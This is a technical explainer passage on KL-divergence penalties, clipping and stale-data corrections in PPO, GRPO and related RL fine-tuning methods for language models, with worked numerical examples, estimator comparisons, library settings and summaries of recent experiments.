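Without the penalty, the same predictions would give the third token an advantage of 0.10, and PPO would make it more likely. The penalty makes the advantage negative, so PPO makes the token less likely. The value function also learns from the penalized sums, so it has to predict future penalties as well as the final score, and its errors affect how strongly the penalty acts on each token.

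The program then multiplies the advantages by the probability ratio to the previous policy and applies clipping. Suppose the clipping range is 0.2 and the first token's ratio has reached 1.25 after a few gradient steps. Because the token's advantage is positive, clipping removes its gradient, including the contributions from both the reward and the anchor penalty. The log-ratios in the table also stay fixed during the round.

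### The separate penalty in GRPO

GRPO has no value function. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. With $w$ for the probability ratio to the previous policy, the objective for each token is

$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\,\hat D$$

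Here $\hat D$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. It isn't clipped, so its gradient remains when clipping removes the reward's gradient. For example, at a token with a ratio of 1.25 and a positive advantage, this gradient still moves the policy toward the reference.

Dividing by $\sigma$ also rescales the reward but not the penalty. Suppose a checker scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model solves the prompt with probability $p$. Then $\sigma$ is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 50% and 0.1 when $p$ is 1%. With the same $\beta$, the penalty is therefore five times weaker relative to the reward on the harder prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with large groups the normalized advantages follow the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the gradient of $p$. If every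 response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, and the penalty is the only term that still changes the policy.

One could include the penalty in GRPO's reward, as PPO does, and then normalize. Yao and colleagues tried this with models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and training collapsed each time. They attribute the failure to the nonlinear objective that normalization creates. Normalization can severely distort the penalty. Suppose all four responses in a group are correct, their total log-ratios are 10, 12, 14 and 16, and $\beta$ is 0.001. The penalized rewards run from 0.990 down to 0.984. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A $\beta$ a thousand times smaller would give the same advantages, so reducing the coefficient doesn't weaken the penalty on such prompts.

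Putting the penalty in the reward works well if the program only subtracts an average and doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested two such methods, and both trained stably with the log-ratio in the reward. PPO systems often rescale too, but *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as dividing the combined reward and penalty by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This scales both by the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change.

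### Charging a token for what follows

The sums in the PPO table charge each token for its own log-ratio and for all the later ones. The gradient of the KL per response has the same structure:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\ell_s\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The choice of a token affects what the model writes next and therefore the later log-ratios. It can't affect the earlier ones, so their contributions average to zero.

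In a two-token example, the policy and the reference both start with A or B, each with a probability of 50%. Their second-token distributions are identical after A but have a KL of 2 nats after B, so the KL per response is 1 nat. The first token's log-ratio is zero for both A and B, so a penalty on the current token alone leaves the choice between them unchanged. It can reduce the KL only by changing what the policy writes after B. The full gradient penalizes B by an average of 2 nats more than A, which moves the policy toward A. If the second-token probabilities stay fixed, lowering B's probability to 40% reduces the KL per response to 0.82 nats, and the KL is lowest when B's probability is 12%.

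GRPO's separate KL term penalizes each token only for the KL at that token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* tested how much this matters by training a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion, with the KL divergence as the only objective. Updates that included the later tokens' log-ratios reduced the KL faster than the best version that used only the current token. Subtracting a baseline or leaving out the earlier tokens' log-ratios improved these updates further by reducing noise. This test favours including the later log-ratios because the two models start far apart and no reward competes with the KL.

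Yao and colleagues added the missing penalty to GRPO in a method called FRPO. It computes the normalized advantage from the scores alone, then subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of the current and later log-ratios. This puts the penalty inside the clipped term, as in PPO, but doesn't require a value function. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and tested them on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

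| Model size | AIME 2024, KL loss | AIME 2024, FRPO | AIME 2025, KL loss | AIME 2025, FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 27.2 | 27.0 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| 4 billion | 46.5 | 41.1 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| 30 billion | 51.3 | 63.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

FRPO did much better on the largest model and worse on the middle one. The large gain on AIME 2025 is partly due to a weak baseline. Training with the separate KL loss raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score only from 21.0 to 22.0, while it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's from 22.3 to 50.9. The derivation shows that the separate loss omits part of the gradient, but these results don't establish that restoring it reliably improves a model's answers.

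### Three ways to estimate the KL divergence

A program can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the KL from sampled text. The three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3, are all functions of the log-ratio $\ell$. The next table applies them to the earlier example, in which the reference gives A and B 50% each and the policy gives A 90%. The last two rows show the gradient with respect to A's logit when the program uses the estimate as a loss and when it subtracts the estimate from the reward. The KL's true gradient is 0.198. A positive number means the penalty moves A back toward 50%.

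| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\ell$ | $\ell^2/2$ | $e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$ |
| Value when the sample is A | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Value when the sample is B | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average value (true KL: 0.37) | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Gradient as a loss | 0 | 0.198 | 0.400 |
| Gradient in the reward | 0.198 | −0.101 | −0.202 |

k3 looks like the best estimator of the KL's value because it is correct on average, never negative, and usually less variable than k1 when the two policies are close, which is why GRPO's developers chose it for the loss. But *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that optimizing the RLHF objective also requires the gradient of the KL, and that an accurate value doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient.

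The KL depends on the policy in two ways. Changing the policy changes the log-ratio of each response, and it also changes how often each response occurs. For any estimator $k$, the gradient of its average therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

When the program uses $k$ as a loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed and computes only $\nabla k$. When the program puts $k$ in the reward, the policy gradient supplies only $k\,\nabla\log\pi$. For k1 or k3, using the estimate in both the loss and the reward gives the full KL gradient. In the k3 column, for example, 0.400 and −0.202 add up to 0.198.

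For k1, the loss part averages to zero, so the reward part alone is correct. Used as a loss, k1 only adds noise and doesn't restrain the policy. For k3, the loss part is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the arguments reversed. For k2, the loss part is exactly the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, even though k2 gives the wrong value. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 as a loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward when the policy generated the samples itself. Their proof treats a whole response as one action. A program that squares each token's log-ratio separately again leaves out the penalty for later tokens.

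k3's restraining effect as a loss is accidental. One can multiply the part $e^{-\ell} - 1$ by any number $\lambda$ without changing the average value, because this part averages to zero. But as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows, the gradient of the loss is then $\lambda$ times that of the reversed KL. A quantity that anyone choosing an estimator would treat as a free setting for reducing noise thus determines how strong the anchor is.

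The reversed KL also changes where training ends. For whole responses, the best policy is no longer $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ but

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{c - r(x,y)}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If A scores 1, B scores 0 and $\beta$ is 0.455, this policy gives A 82% instead of 90%. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it leaves B with 4.8%, whereas the intended penalty would leave it with 0.005%. The reversed KL grows without bound as the probability of any response approaches zero, so it protects responses that the reference model often gives and the reward disfavours.

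On individual samples, k3 as a loss is often the weaker restraint. Its pull on a sampled token is $1 - e^{-\ell}$, which never exceeds 1, while the correct pull, $\ell$, keeps growing as the policy makes the token more likely. On tokens that the policy has made rare, k3's pull is much stronger than the correct one. In the example, it is −4 for B, compared with −1.61. B makes up only one sample in ten there but contributes nine tenths of k3's average gradient, so a small batch can easily miss most of that gradient.

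### What experiments with the estimators found

Experiments agree with the theory about which configurations fail. *A Comedy of Estimators* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely for all four values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. A possible reason is that the gradient can have the wrong sign, as in the example, and push the policy further from the reference. With k1 as a loss, some runs were unstable, including most of the Llama runs. Liu and colleagues used k1 as a loss with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and obtained nearly the same curves as with no penalty, even with a $\beta$ of 0.5.

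The evidence is less uniform for the two popular configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, both trained stably, but k1 in the reward led to better models. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, its average relative advantage for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions outside the training domain, compared with 16% and 4% for the Llama model. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a $\beta$ of 0.001 and found that k3's gradient and the correct one gave almost the same reward at the same KL. The paper suggests that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for both directions of the KL to behave alike. In the imitation task, where the models were far apart, k3 as a loss made little progress, while the correct gradient for single tokens steadily reduced the KL.

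The comparison between k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss also changes two things at once. k1 in the reward has the intended KL direction and includes later tokens' log-ratios in each token's penalty, while k3 as a loss does neither, so either difference could explain the better results. Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of direction more closely by comparing k2 and k3, both as losses. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference and gave less variable rewards, as expected from its stronger pull on tokens that have become more likely.

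### Correcting for samples from the previous policy

So far the samples have come from the policy whose KL the program estimates, but this is true only at the first gradient step of a round. After that, the policy has changed, so a plain average over the old samples weights each token by its probability under the old policy instead of the current one.

The remedy is to multiply each estimate by the probability ratio $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO does this automatically for its penalty, because the penalty is part of the advantage and the objective multiplies the advantage by $w$. GRPO multiplies only the reward term. Zhang and colleagues identify the missing factor and propose $w$ times k3 as the corrected penalty. This also repairs the direction of the KL, provided that the program differentiates $w$ as well:

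$$\nabla(w\,k_3) = w\,(k_3 + 1 - e^{-\ell})\,\nabla\log\pi = w\,\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$$

The average of the right-hand side over the previous policy's samples is exactly the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single token. The correction matters even at the first gradient step, because $w$ equals 1 there but its gradient isn't zero. The correction still leaves out the KL penalty for later tokens.

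The sampling error is modest for small updates. Suppose the previous policy and the reference both give A 50%, and the current policy gives it 60%, a ratio of 1.2. The gradient of the uncorrected k3 loss is 0.108, compared with 0.100 with samples from the current policy. The intended KL has a gradient of 0.097. The error grows as the policies move apart. Zhang and colleagues' complete method scored up to 6 percentage points higher on AIME than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but it also changed the clipping and periodically updated the reference model, so the gain can't be attributed to adding the missing weight alone.

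An exact correction for a whole response would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of only 1.01, the product is about 21,000, so a few responses can dominate the batch. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, weight each token by its own ratio only, but penalize it for current and later log-ratios. They prove that, under conditions on coverage and on what the policy can represent, the expected update is zero only at the intended optimum, even when the samples are old. Their practical version limits how many later tokens count and how much each can add. It reached higher average accuracy than GRPO in all seven of their comparisons with old samples, by up to 2.6 percentage points. The method replaces clipping with a proximal KL penalty, measured from a recent policy that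 they replace periodically. An anchor penalty can be calculated over later tokens in the same way, since it differs only in keeping its reference fixed.

### When clipping never acts

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, because every probability ratio is then exactly 1. If the program takes only one step per batch, clipping never has any effect, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

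The gradient of the KL penalty to the reference model is zero at the first step of the run, when the policy still equals the reference model. From the second batch on, the penalty acts at every step, because the reference model stays fixed when the program samples a new batch. At the first step on a new batch, a token whose probability has risen to $e^2$ times its reference value has a log-ratio of 2 to the reference model, even though its ratio to the previous policy is 1.

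Training with one update per batch is common. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used open-source training library, gives this as the default for GRPO and notes that the clipped objective then reduces to the unclipped one. An older version of the page says that this default follows the original GRPO paper. A single pass over the data can still include several updates. The InstructGPT run passed over each batch once but split it into eight minibatches, so clipping could act on the last seven of the eight updates. The ratio can also differ from 1 at the first update if its denominator comes from a sampler that is out of date or computes slightly different probabilities.

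With one update per batch and a $\beta$ of zero, neither the anchor penalty nor clipping has any effect. The learning rate and other general optimizer settings then limit each update.

Making only one update per batch also makes the reported loss misleading. Every ratio is then 1, so in the original form of GRPO the reward term is the average of the group's advantages, which is zero by construction. The reported loss therefore equals $\beta$ times the estimated KL from the reference model. It starts at zero and usually rises during training, even though the reward still produces a gradient.

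### Settings and logs in common libraries

Libraries have separate settings for the two restraints, but the names don't always make the difference clear. The table lists settings for three open-source libraries, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. The TRL settings come from Hugging Face. The verl and OpenRLHF settings come from *A Comedy of Estimators*, which recommends them for putting k1 in the reward.

| Library | Setting | Restraint | Effect |
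|---|---|---|---|
| TRL (GRPO) | `beta` | Anchor penalty | Sets the coefficient; zero leaves the KL term out |
| TRL (GRPO) | `epsilon` | Clipping | Sets the range around a ratio of 1 |
| TRL (GRPO) | `num_iterations` | Clipping | Sets the updates per batch; at 1, clipping doesn't act |
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` | Anchor penalty | Subtracts the penalty from the reward |
| verl | `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` | Anchor penalty | Selects k1 |
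| OpenRLHF | `--kl_estimator k1` | Anchor penalty | Selects k1 |
| OpenRLHF | `--use_kl_loss` | Anchor penalty | Uses the penalty as a loss; omit it to keep the penalty in the reward |

Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* uses the same names as TRL and lists defaults of 0 for `beta`, 1 for `num_iterations` and 0.2 for `epsilon`. With `beta` at zero, the software doesn't load a reference model, which saves memory. A user who keeps all three defaults therefore trains with neither restraint, even though `epsilon` is nonzero. An `epsilon` of 0.2 allows probability ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. The page incorrectly gives the range as roughly −1.2 to 1.2, but a probability ratio can't be negative.

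An unusually large `epsilon` can disable most of the clipping even with several updates per batch. Hugging Face lists the settings of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, as a `beta` of 0.001 and an `epsilon` of 10, which puts the clipping range for the probability ratio at −9 to 11. The ratio can't be negative, so clipping never affects tokens with a negative advantage. It affects tokens with a positive advantage only once they have become 11 times as likely within one round.

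In training logs, "KL" may refer to the divergence from either the reference model or the previous policy. Yao and colleagues report a lower "PPO-KL" for their method and interpret it as less drift from the reference model. PPO software often uses that name for the KL between the current and previous policies, in which case the lower value would indicate smaller updates and reveal little about the distance from the reference. The two can be distinguished over time because a KL from the previous policy returns to zero at the first gradient step of every round, apart from numerical error, while a KL from a fixed reference carries over between rounds. If the program makes one update per batch and measures the KL from the previous policy before that update, the KL stays at zero throughout the run, as does the fraction of clipped tokens.

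## Which policy should an update be measured from when the data are stale?

In textbook PPO, the previous policy generates the batch, and the algorithm uses its recorded probabilities both to correct for the responses coming from an earlier version of the model and to set the point from which clipping measures movement. Large systems often train on responses from a model that is several updates old. The correction must still use that model's probabilities, but the limit on movement can be measured from a more recent model.

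### Why the sampler differs from the trainer

A system that alternates between generating and training has to wait for the longest response in each batch, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by training asynchronously. Some machines generate responses continuously, while others update the model whenever a batch is ready. When new weights arrive, the generating machines interrupt their unfinished responses and continue them with the new weights, so one response may contain parts written by several versions of the model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 250 training steps took 25 hours instead of 58, and the result on AIME 2024 was the same (63%).

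The sampler can also differ from the trainer when both have the same weights. Generation and training use different software, which may add the same numbers in a different order or at a different precision, and the rounding errors change the token probabilities. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this numerical discrepancy from the effect of old weights. Write $\pi_{\text{samp}}$ for the sampler's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{lag}}$ for the probabilities that the training software computes from the sampler's weights. For each token,

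$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{samp}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{lag}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{lag}}}{\pi_{\text{samp}}}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

Suppose the sampler recorded a probability of 20% for a token, the training software computes 21% from the same weights, and the current policy gives it 33%. The total ratio of 1.65 is the product of a policy lag of 1.57 and a numerical discrepancy of 1.05. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO's usual clipping doesn't address the numerical discrepancy, because it handles only the ratio between two sets of trainer probabilities.

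Numerical differences between the inference engine and the trainer can alone cause training to fail. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared a standard inference engine with one that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. Both runs trained a 30-billion-parameter model with one update per batch. With the standard engine, the training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280. With the exact engine, it kept rising and reached 0.75.

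The same paper then reports GRPO runs on a smaller model that used either the sampler's recorded probabilities or the trainer's recomputed ones as the denominator of the probability ratio. The reward degraded with both denominators but stayed near 0.93 with the exact engine. Changing the denominator therefore didn't solve the numerical problem in these runs, although a combination of existing corrections came close to the exact engine's results.

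Researchers disagree about whether the discrepancy grows during training. Li and colleagues found it roughly constant, but *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes it as a problem that develops as optimization proceeds and that a lower learning rate can suppress. Both findings may be correct, because Li and colleagues measured only 40 training steps in runs that had not collapsed.

### Separating the two jobs

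Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, split the previous policy into two. The behavior policy is the one that generated the data, called the sampler here. The proximal policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, is any recent policy from which the algorithm limits movement. Their version of PPO's clipped objective is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{samp}}}\,\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

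The first factor corrects for the sampler, and only $\rho$ determines whether clipping applies. If the two policies are the same, the first factor is 1 and the formula is ordinary PPO.

Suppose again that the sampler gave a token a probability of 20%, the policy at the start of the current round gave it 30%, and the current policy gives it 33%. The advantage is 1 and the clipping range is 0.2.

| Policies in the objective | Ratio that clipping checks | Weight on the token's gradient |
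|---|---|---|
| Sampler for both jobs | 1.65 | 0 |
| Recent policy for both jobs | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Sampler for correction, recent policy for clipping | 1.10 | 1.65 |

If the sampler is used both to weight the token and to limit the update, the ratio is already 1.5 at the start of the round, so clipping removes the token's gradient before the first step on the batch. If the recent policy is used for both, the token can still contribute, but its weight is too low because it is computed as if the sampler had produced the token 30% of the time instead of 20%. Using the sampler for the weight and the recent policy for the limit avoids both errors.

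Hilton and colleagues tested these options on 16 video games by holding data in a buffer before training on them. Using the recent policy for both purposes made training highly unstable after even a short delay. Using the policy that generated the data for both slowed learning. With the separated objective, performance fell little until the data were about eight rounds old.

Hilton and colleagues conclude that the proximal policy's age matters, not whether it generated the data. This challenges TRPO's rationale for staying near the policy that generated the data. They argue instead that the algorithm needs to limit how fast the policy changes. Their results support this only for moderately old data. When the data were very old, measuring movement from the policy that generated them added helpful stability.

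They also tried a moving average of recent weights as the proximal policy, which gave a small but consistent improvement. Fu and colleagues considered this too resource-intensive for large language models, so AReaL uses the weights from just before each training step and recomputes the token probabilities when a batch arrives.

### How much the separation helps language models

Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on staleness, counted in training steps. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent. The starting model scored 29.3, and fully synchronous training reached 42.0.

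| Maximum staleness | Standard PPO | Separated objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The separated objective did better in every row, and at every staleness on two of the three other mathematics tests. On the third, MATH 500, the two objectives were practically equal at a staleness of 1 or 2, and the separated objective did better beyond that. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each setting had only one run. Standard PPO scored worst, below the starting model, at a staleness of 4 rather than at the larger values, so chance probably contributed. The separated objective also lost accuracy when the data were very old, so AReaL still needs a limit on staleness.

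Li and colleagues report a less favourable result for measuring updates from a recent policy. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps without updating the sampler. PPO ended at 0% accuracy when it clipped around the policy from before each batch, compared with 46.5% for training on fresh data. Their own method, which clips movement from the sampler's weights, reached 31.7%.

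This result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of clipping policy, because the method also subtracts an average from the gradient and can refresh the sampler early. A method with importance weights, the same kind of subtraction and no clipping did about as well, at 32.0%. But the result does show a risk in limiting updates around a recent policy, since this controls each step but not the total distance from an unchanging sampler, and the correction for old data becomes less reliable as that distance grows.

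Li and colleagues therefore monitor the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted batch. They refresh the sampler when this number falls below half the actual sample size. In their runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance weighting without this refresh began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below that threshold.

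### Measuring from a recent policy: Proximal KL

Proximal KL, the October 2026 method in which Bai and colleagues replaced clipping with a KL penalty, keeps the two policies separate. For each round, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prox}})$$

This is the mirror descent step with $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ in place of $\pi_t$. (Bai and colleagues write the coefficient as $\beta$, although it isn't an anchor coefficient.) The method uses two ratios for each token:

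$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The training program works as follows:

1. It freezes a copy of the current model as the proximal policy.
2. It takes new or reused responses with the probabilities that the sampler recorded, and computes each response's advantage within its group.
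3. For each token, it subtracts from the advantage $1/\eta$ times the sum of $\log\rho$ over that token and later ones. It caps each log-ratio, usually at ±0.05, and may ignore tokens beyond a certain distance.
4. It multiplies the result by $w_i$ and takes a gradient step.
5. After a set number of steps, it replaces the frozen copy. The sampler receives new weights on a separate schedule.

For the token in the example, $w$ is 1.65 and $\log\rho$ is 0.095, which the program caps at 0.05. With the default coefficient of 0.3, the token's own penalty is 0.015. If the next 19 tokens also reach the cap and the rest add nothing, the total penalty is 0.3. An advantage of 1 then falls to 0.7, and the weight on the gradient falls from 1.65 to $1.65 \times 0.7 \approx 1.16$, so the penalty weakens the update gradually instead of switching it off at a threshold as clipping does.

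Bai and colleagues' proof that old samples don't move the optimum depends on charging for later tokens. As with the anchor penalty, the reward minus the full KL charge is the same for every response at the round's best policy, here $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x)$. Moving the charges for earlier tokens to the other side gives

$$r(x,y) - \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{j=i}^{T}\log\rho_j = \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x) + \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\log\rho_j$$

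The right-hand side depends only on the text before token $i$, so every candidate for token $i$ has the same coefficient, whichever policy writes the rest of the response. After weighting by $w_i$, the average gradient is zero because the candidates' probabilities must sum to one. The practical method departs from this proof when it caps the penalties, ignores distant tokens, or divides rewards by the group's standard deviation.

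### What the Proximal KL experiments test

The main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on eight benchmarks. Bai and colleagues pooled the answers from all eight, so benchmarks with more sampled answers have more weight in the result. Proximal KL beat GRPO in seven comparisons. Six of these used responses up to about 4 or 16 versions old, and one used each batch of fresh responses for four updates. With fresh responses and one update per batch, the two methods were about equal.

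On the 4-billion-parameter model, the method's advantage grew with staleness, from 0.9 points at a staleness of 4 (48.1% against 47.2%) to 2.3 points at 16 (48.4% against 46.1%). These figures come from single runs, whereas the 1.7-billion-parameter results average three seeds. Bai and colleagues adjusted the method's coefficient and the number of later tokens by hand for some settings, which may account for part of the gain.

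In these experiments, GRPO also used separate sampler and proximal policies, so the comparison tests a KL penalty against clipping around a recent policy, not whether a recent policy is a better starting point than the sampler. The evidence for the sampler correction is more direct. When Bai and colleagues removed the weights $w_i$, or replaced them with one average ratio per response, accuracy on held-out problems fell substantially.

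But correcting for the sampler isn't enough. In another set of runs, the sampler received new weights only every 64 updates. Two methods that used importance weights but didn't limit how far the policy could move from a recent one had large drops in training accuracy on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. Proximal KL and GRPO avoided such drops. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates with Proximal KL and 640 with GRPO, although Proximal KL replaced its proximal policy twice as often.

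### Measuring from the sampler: KLPO

Zhang makes the opposite choice in KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), in a paper revised the same month. KLPO measures the KL from the sampler itself, so the best policy for a whole response is $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{samp}}\,e^{\eta r}$. Taking logarithms gives one equation for every response:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - c(x)$$

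Here $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. KLPO trains the policy to satisfy this equation by least squares. With $d$ for the difference between the two sides when $\pi$ replaces $\pi^*$, the gradients of the regression loss and of the negative KL-regularized objective are

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{samp}}}\big[d\,\nabla\log\pi\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{samp}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{samp}}}\,d\,\nabla\log\pi\Big]$$

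The objective is an average over the current policy's responses, so estimating it from the sampler's responses requires importance weights. The regression instead fits an equation that holds for each response separately. If the model can satisfy all the equations exactly, how often each response appears in the data doesn't change the solution, as long as every response can occur. The sampler's probability still matters, but only through a logarithm. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, the importance weight for the whole response is about 21,000, while the log-ratio is only about 10.

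The constant $c(x)$ is difficult to estimate from one response. REBEL removes it by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Zhang's main version instead works token by token, with the sampler's advantages in place of the rewards. Because these advantages average to zero, the fitted constant at each position becomes $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{samp}} \,\|\, \pi)$ for the next token. One form of the resulting update direction is

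$$\Big(r - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{samp}}(y_i)}\Big)\Big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_{\text{samp}}}[\nabla\log\pi(v)]\Big)$$

Subtracting the sampler's average gradient lets the update use the final reward instead of an estimated advantage. One response per prompt is then enough, which helps when a response includes minutes of tool use. However, the program must either store the sampler's full next-token distribution at every position or draw at least one extra token there to estimate the average. It doesn't have to continue the response from these extra tokens.

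Zhang leaves large-scale evaluation to future work. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who start from the same token-level step. Their practical loss keeps GRPO's advantages and a similar clipping rule, but replaces the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{samp}}$ with approximately $(1-\pi_{\text{samp}})/(1-\pi)$. For the example token, this is 1.19 instead of 1.65. When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained with this loss, its average accuracy on three years of AIME problems peaked at 50.5%, 3.1 to 11.0 points above four alternatives. This is only indirect support for KLPO, because the practical loss drops the log-ratio from the coefficient.

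### Comparing the two choices

The two methods have different target policies when the sampler is old. Suppose that, for some prompt, response A scores 1, response B scores 0, and $\eta = 1$. The current policy gives A a probability of 85%.

| KL measured from | Its probability of A | Best probability of A for this step |
|---|---|---|
| An old sampler | 50% | 73% |
| A newer sampler | 80% | 92% |
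| The current policy, frozen at the start of the round | 85% | 94% |

With data from the old sampler, KLPO would lower A's probability from 85% toward 73%, even though A is the better response. Fu and colleagues also give this as their reason for not measuring movement from the sampler. If half the data come from each sampler, the regression settles at 82%, still below the current policy's 85%. Zhang acknowledges that training on data from several sampler versions produces a compromise that depends on how old the data are. Proximal KL has a single target in each round, regardless of which samplers generated the responses.

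The pull toward the sampler also helps by keeping the policy where the data are informative, which may explain why Hilton and colleagues found it useful for very old data. The pull weakens as $\eta$ increases.

| | Proximal KL | KLPO, token-level version |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for old data | One importance weight per token | None; the regression uses a log-ratio |
| Responses per prompt | At least two | One |
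| Additional requirements | Probabilities from the frozen policy | The sampler's next-token distribution, or extra sampled tokens |
| Conditions for the exact theory | The sampler covers all relevant text, and the policy is flexible enough | The same, and each response is complete, from one sampler version and not selected by its outcome |
| Evidence | Seven comparisons with GRPO on old or reused data | Theory |

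Current systems often violate KLPO's last two data conditions. AReaL continues interrupted responses with new weights, and Bai and colleagues discarded groups with identical rewards when training the 4-billion-parameter model. KLPO also needs accurate sampler probabilities, because an error in them shifts the log-ratio it fits. In Proximal KL, such an error changes $w_i$ but not the distance from the proximal policy, because the trainer computes both probabilities in $\rho_i$.

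For moderately old data, existing evidence favours measuring the update from a recent proximal policy and correcting separately for the sampler. No experiment has yet compared Proximal KL with KLPO directly.

### Neither choice anchors the model to its starting point

Suppose the original reference model gave the example token a probability of 5%. The current policy's 33% is then 6.6 times the reference probability, 1.65 times the sampler's and 1.1 times the proximal policy's. Only the ratio of 6.6 measures the change since training began, and it appears in neither Proximal KL nor KLPO.

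Both methods let the policy move further from the initial model each time they replace the policy they measure from. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.3, an exact Proximal KL step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28, so a model that starts with a 1% chance of answering correctly reaches 22%, 89% and 99.6% in three rounds. Bai and colleagues state that their KL term doesn't hold the model near its initial version, and none of their runs includes a penalty that would.

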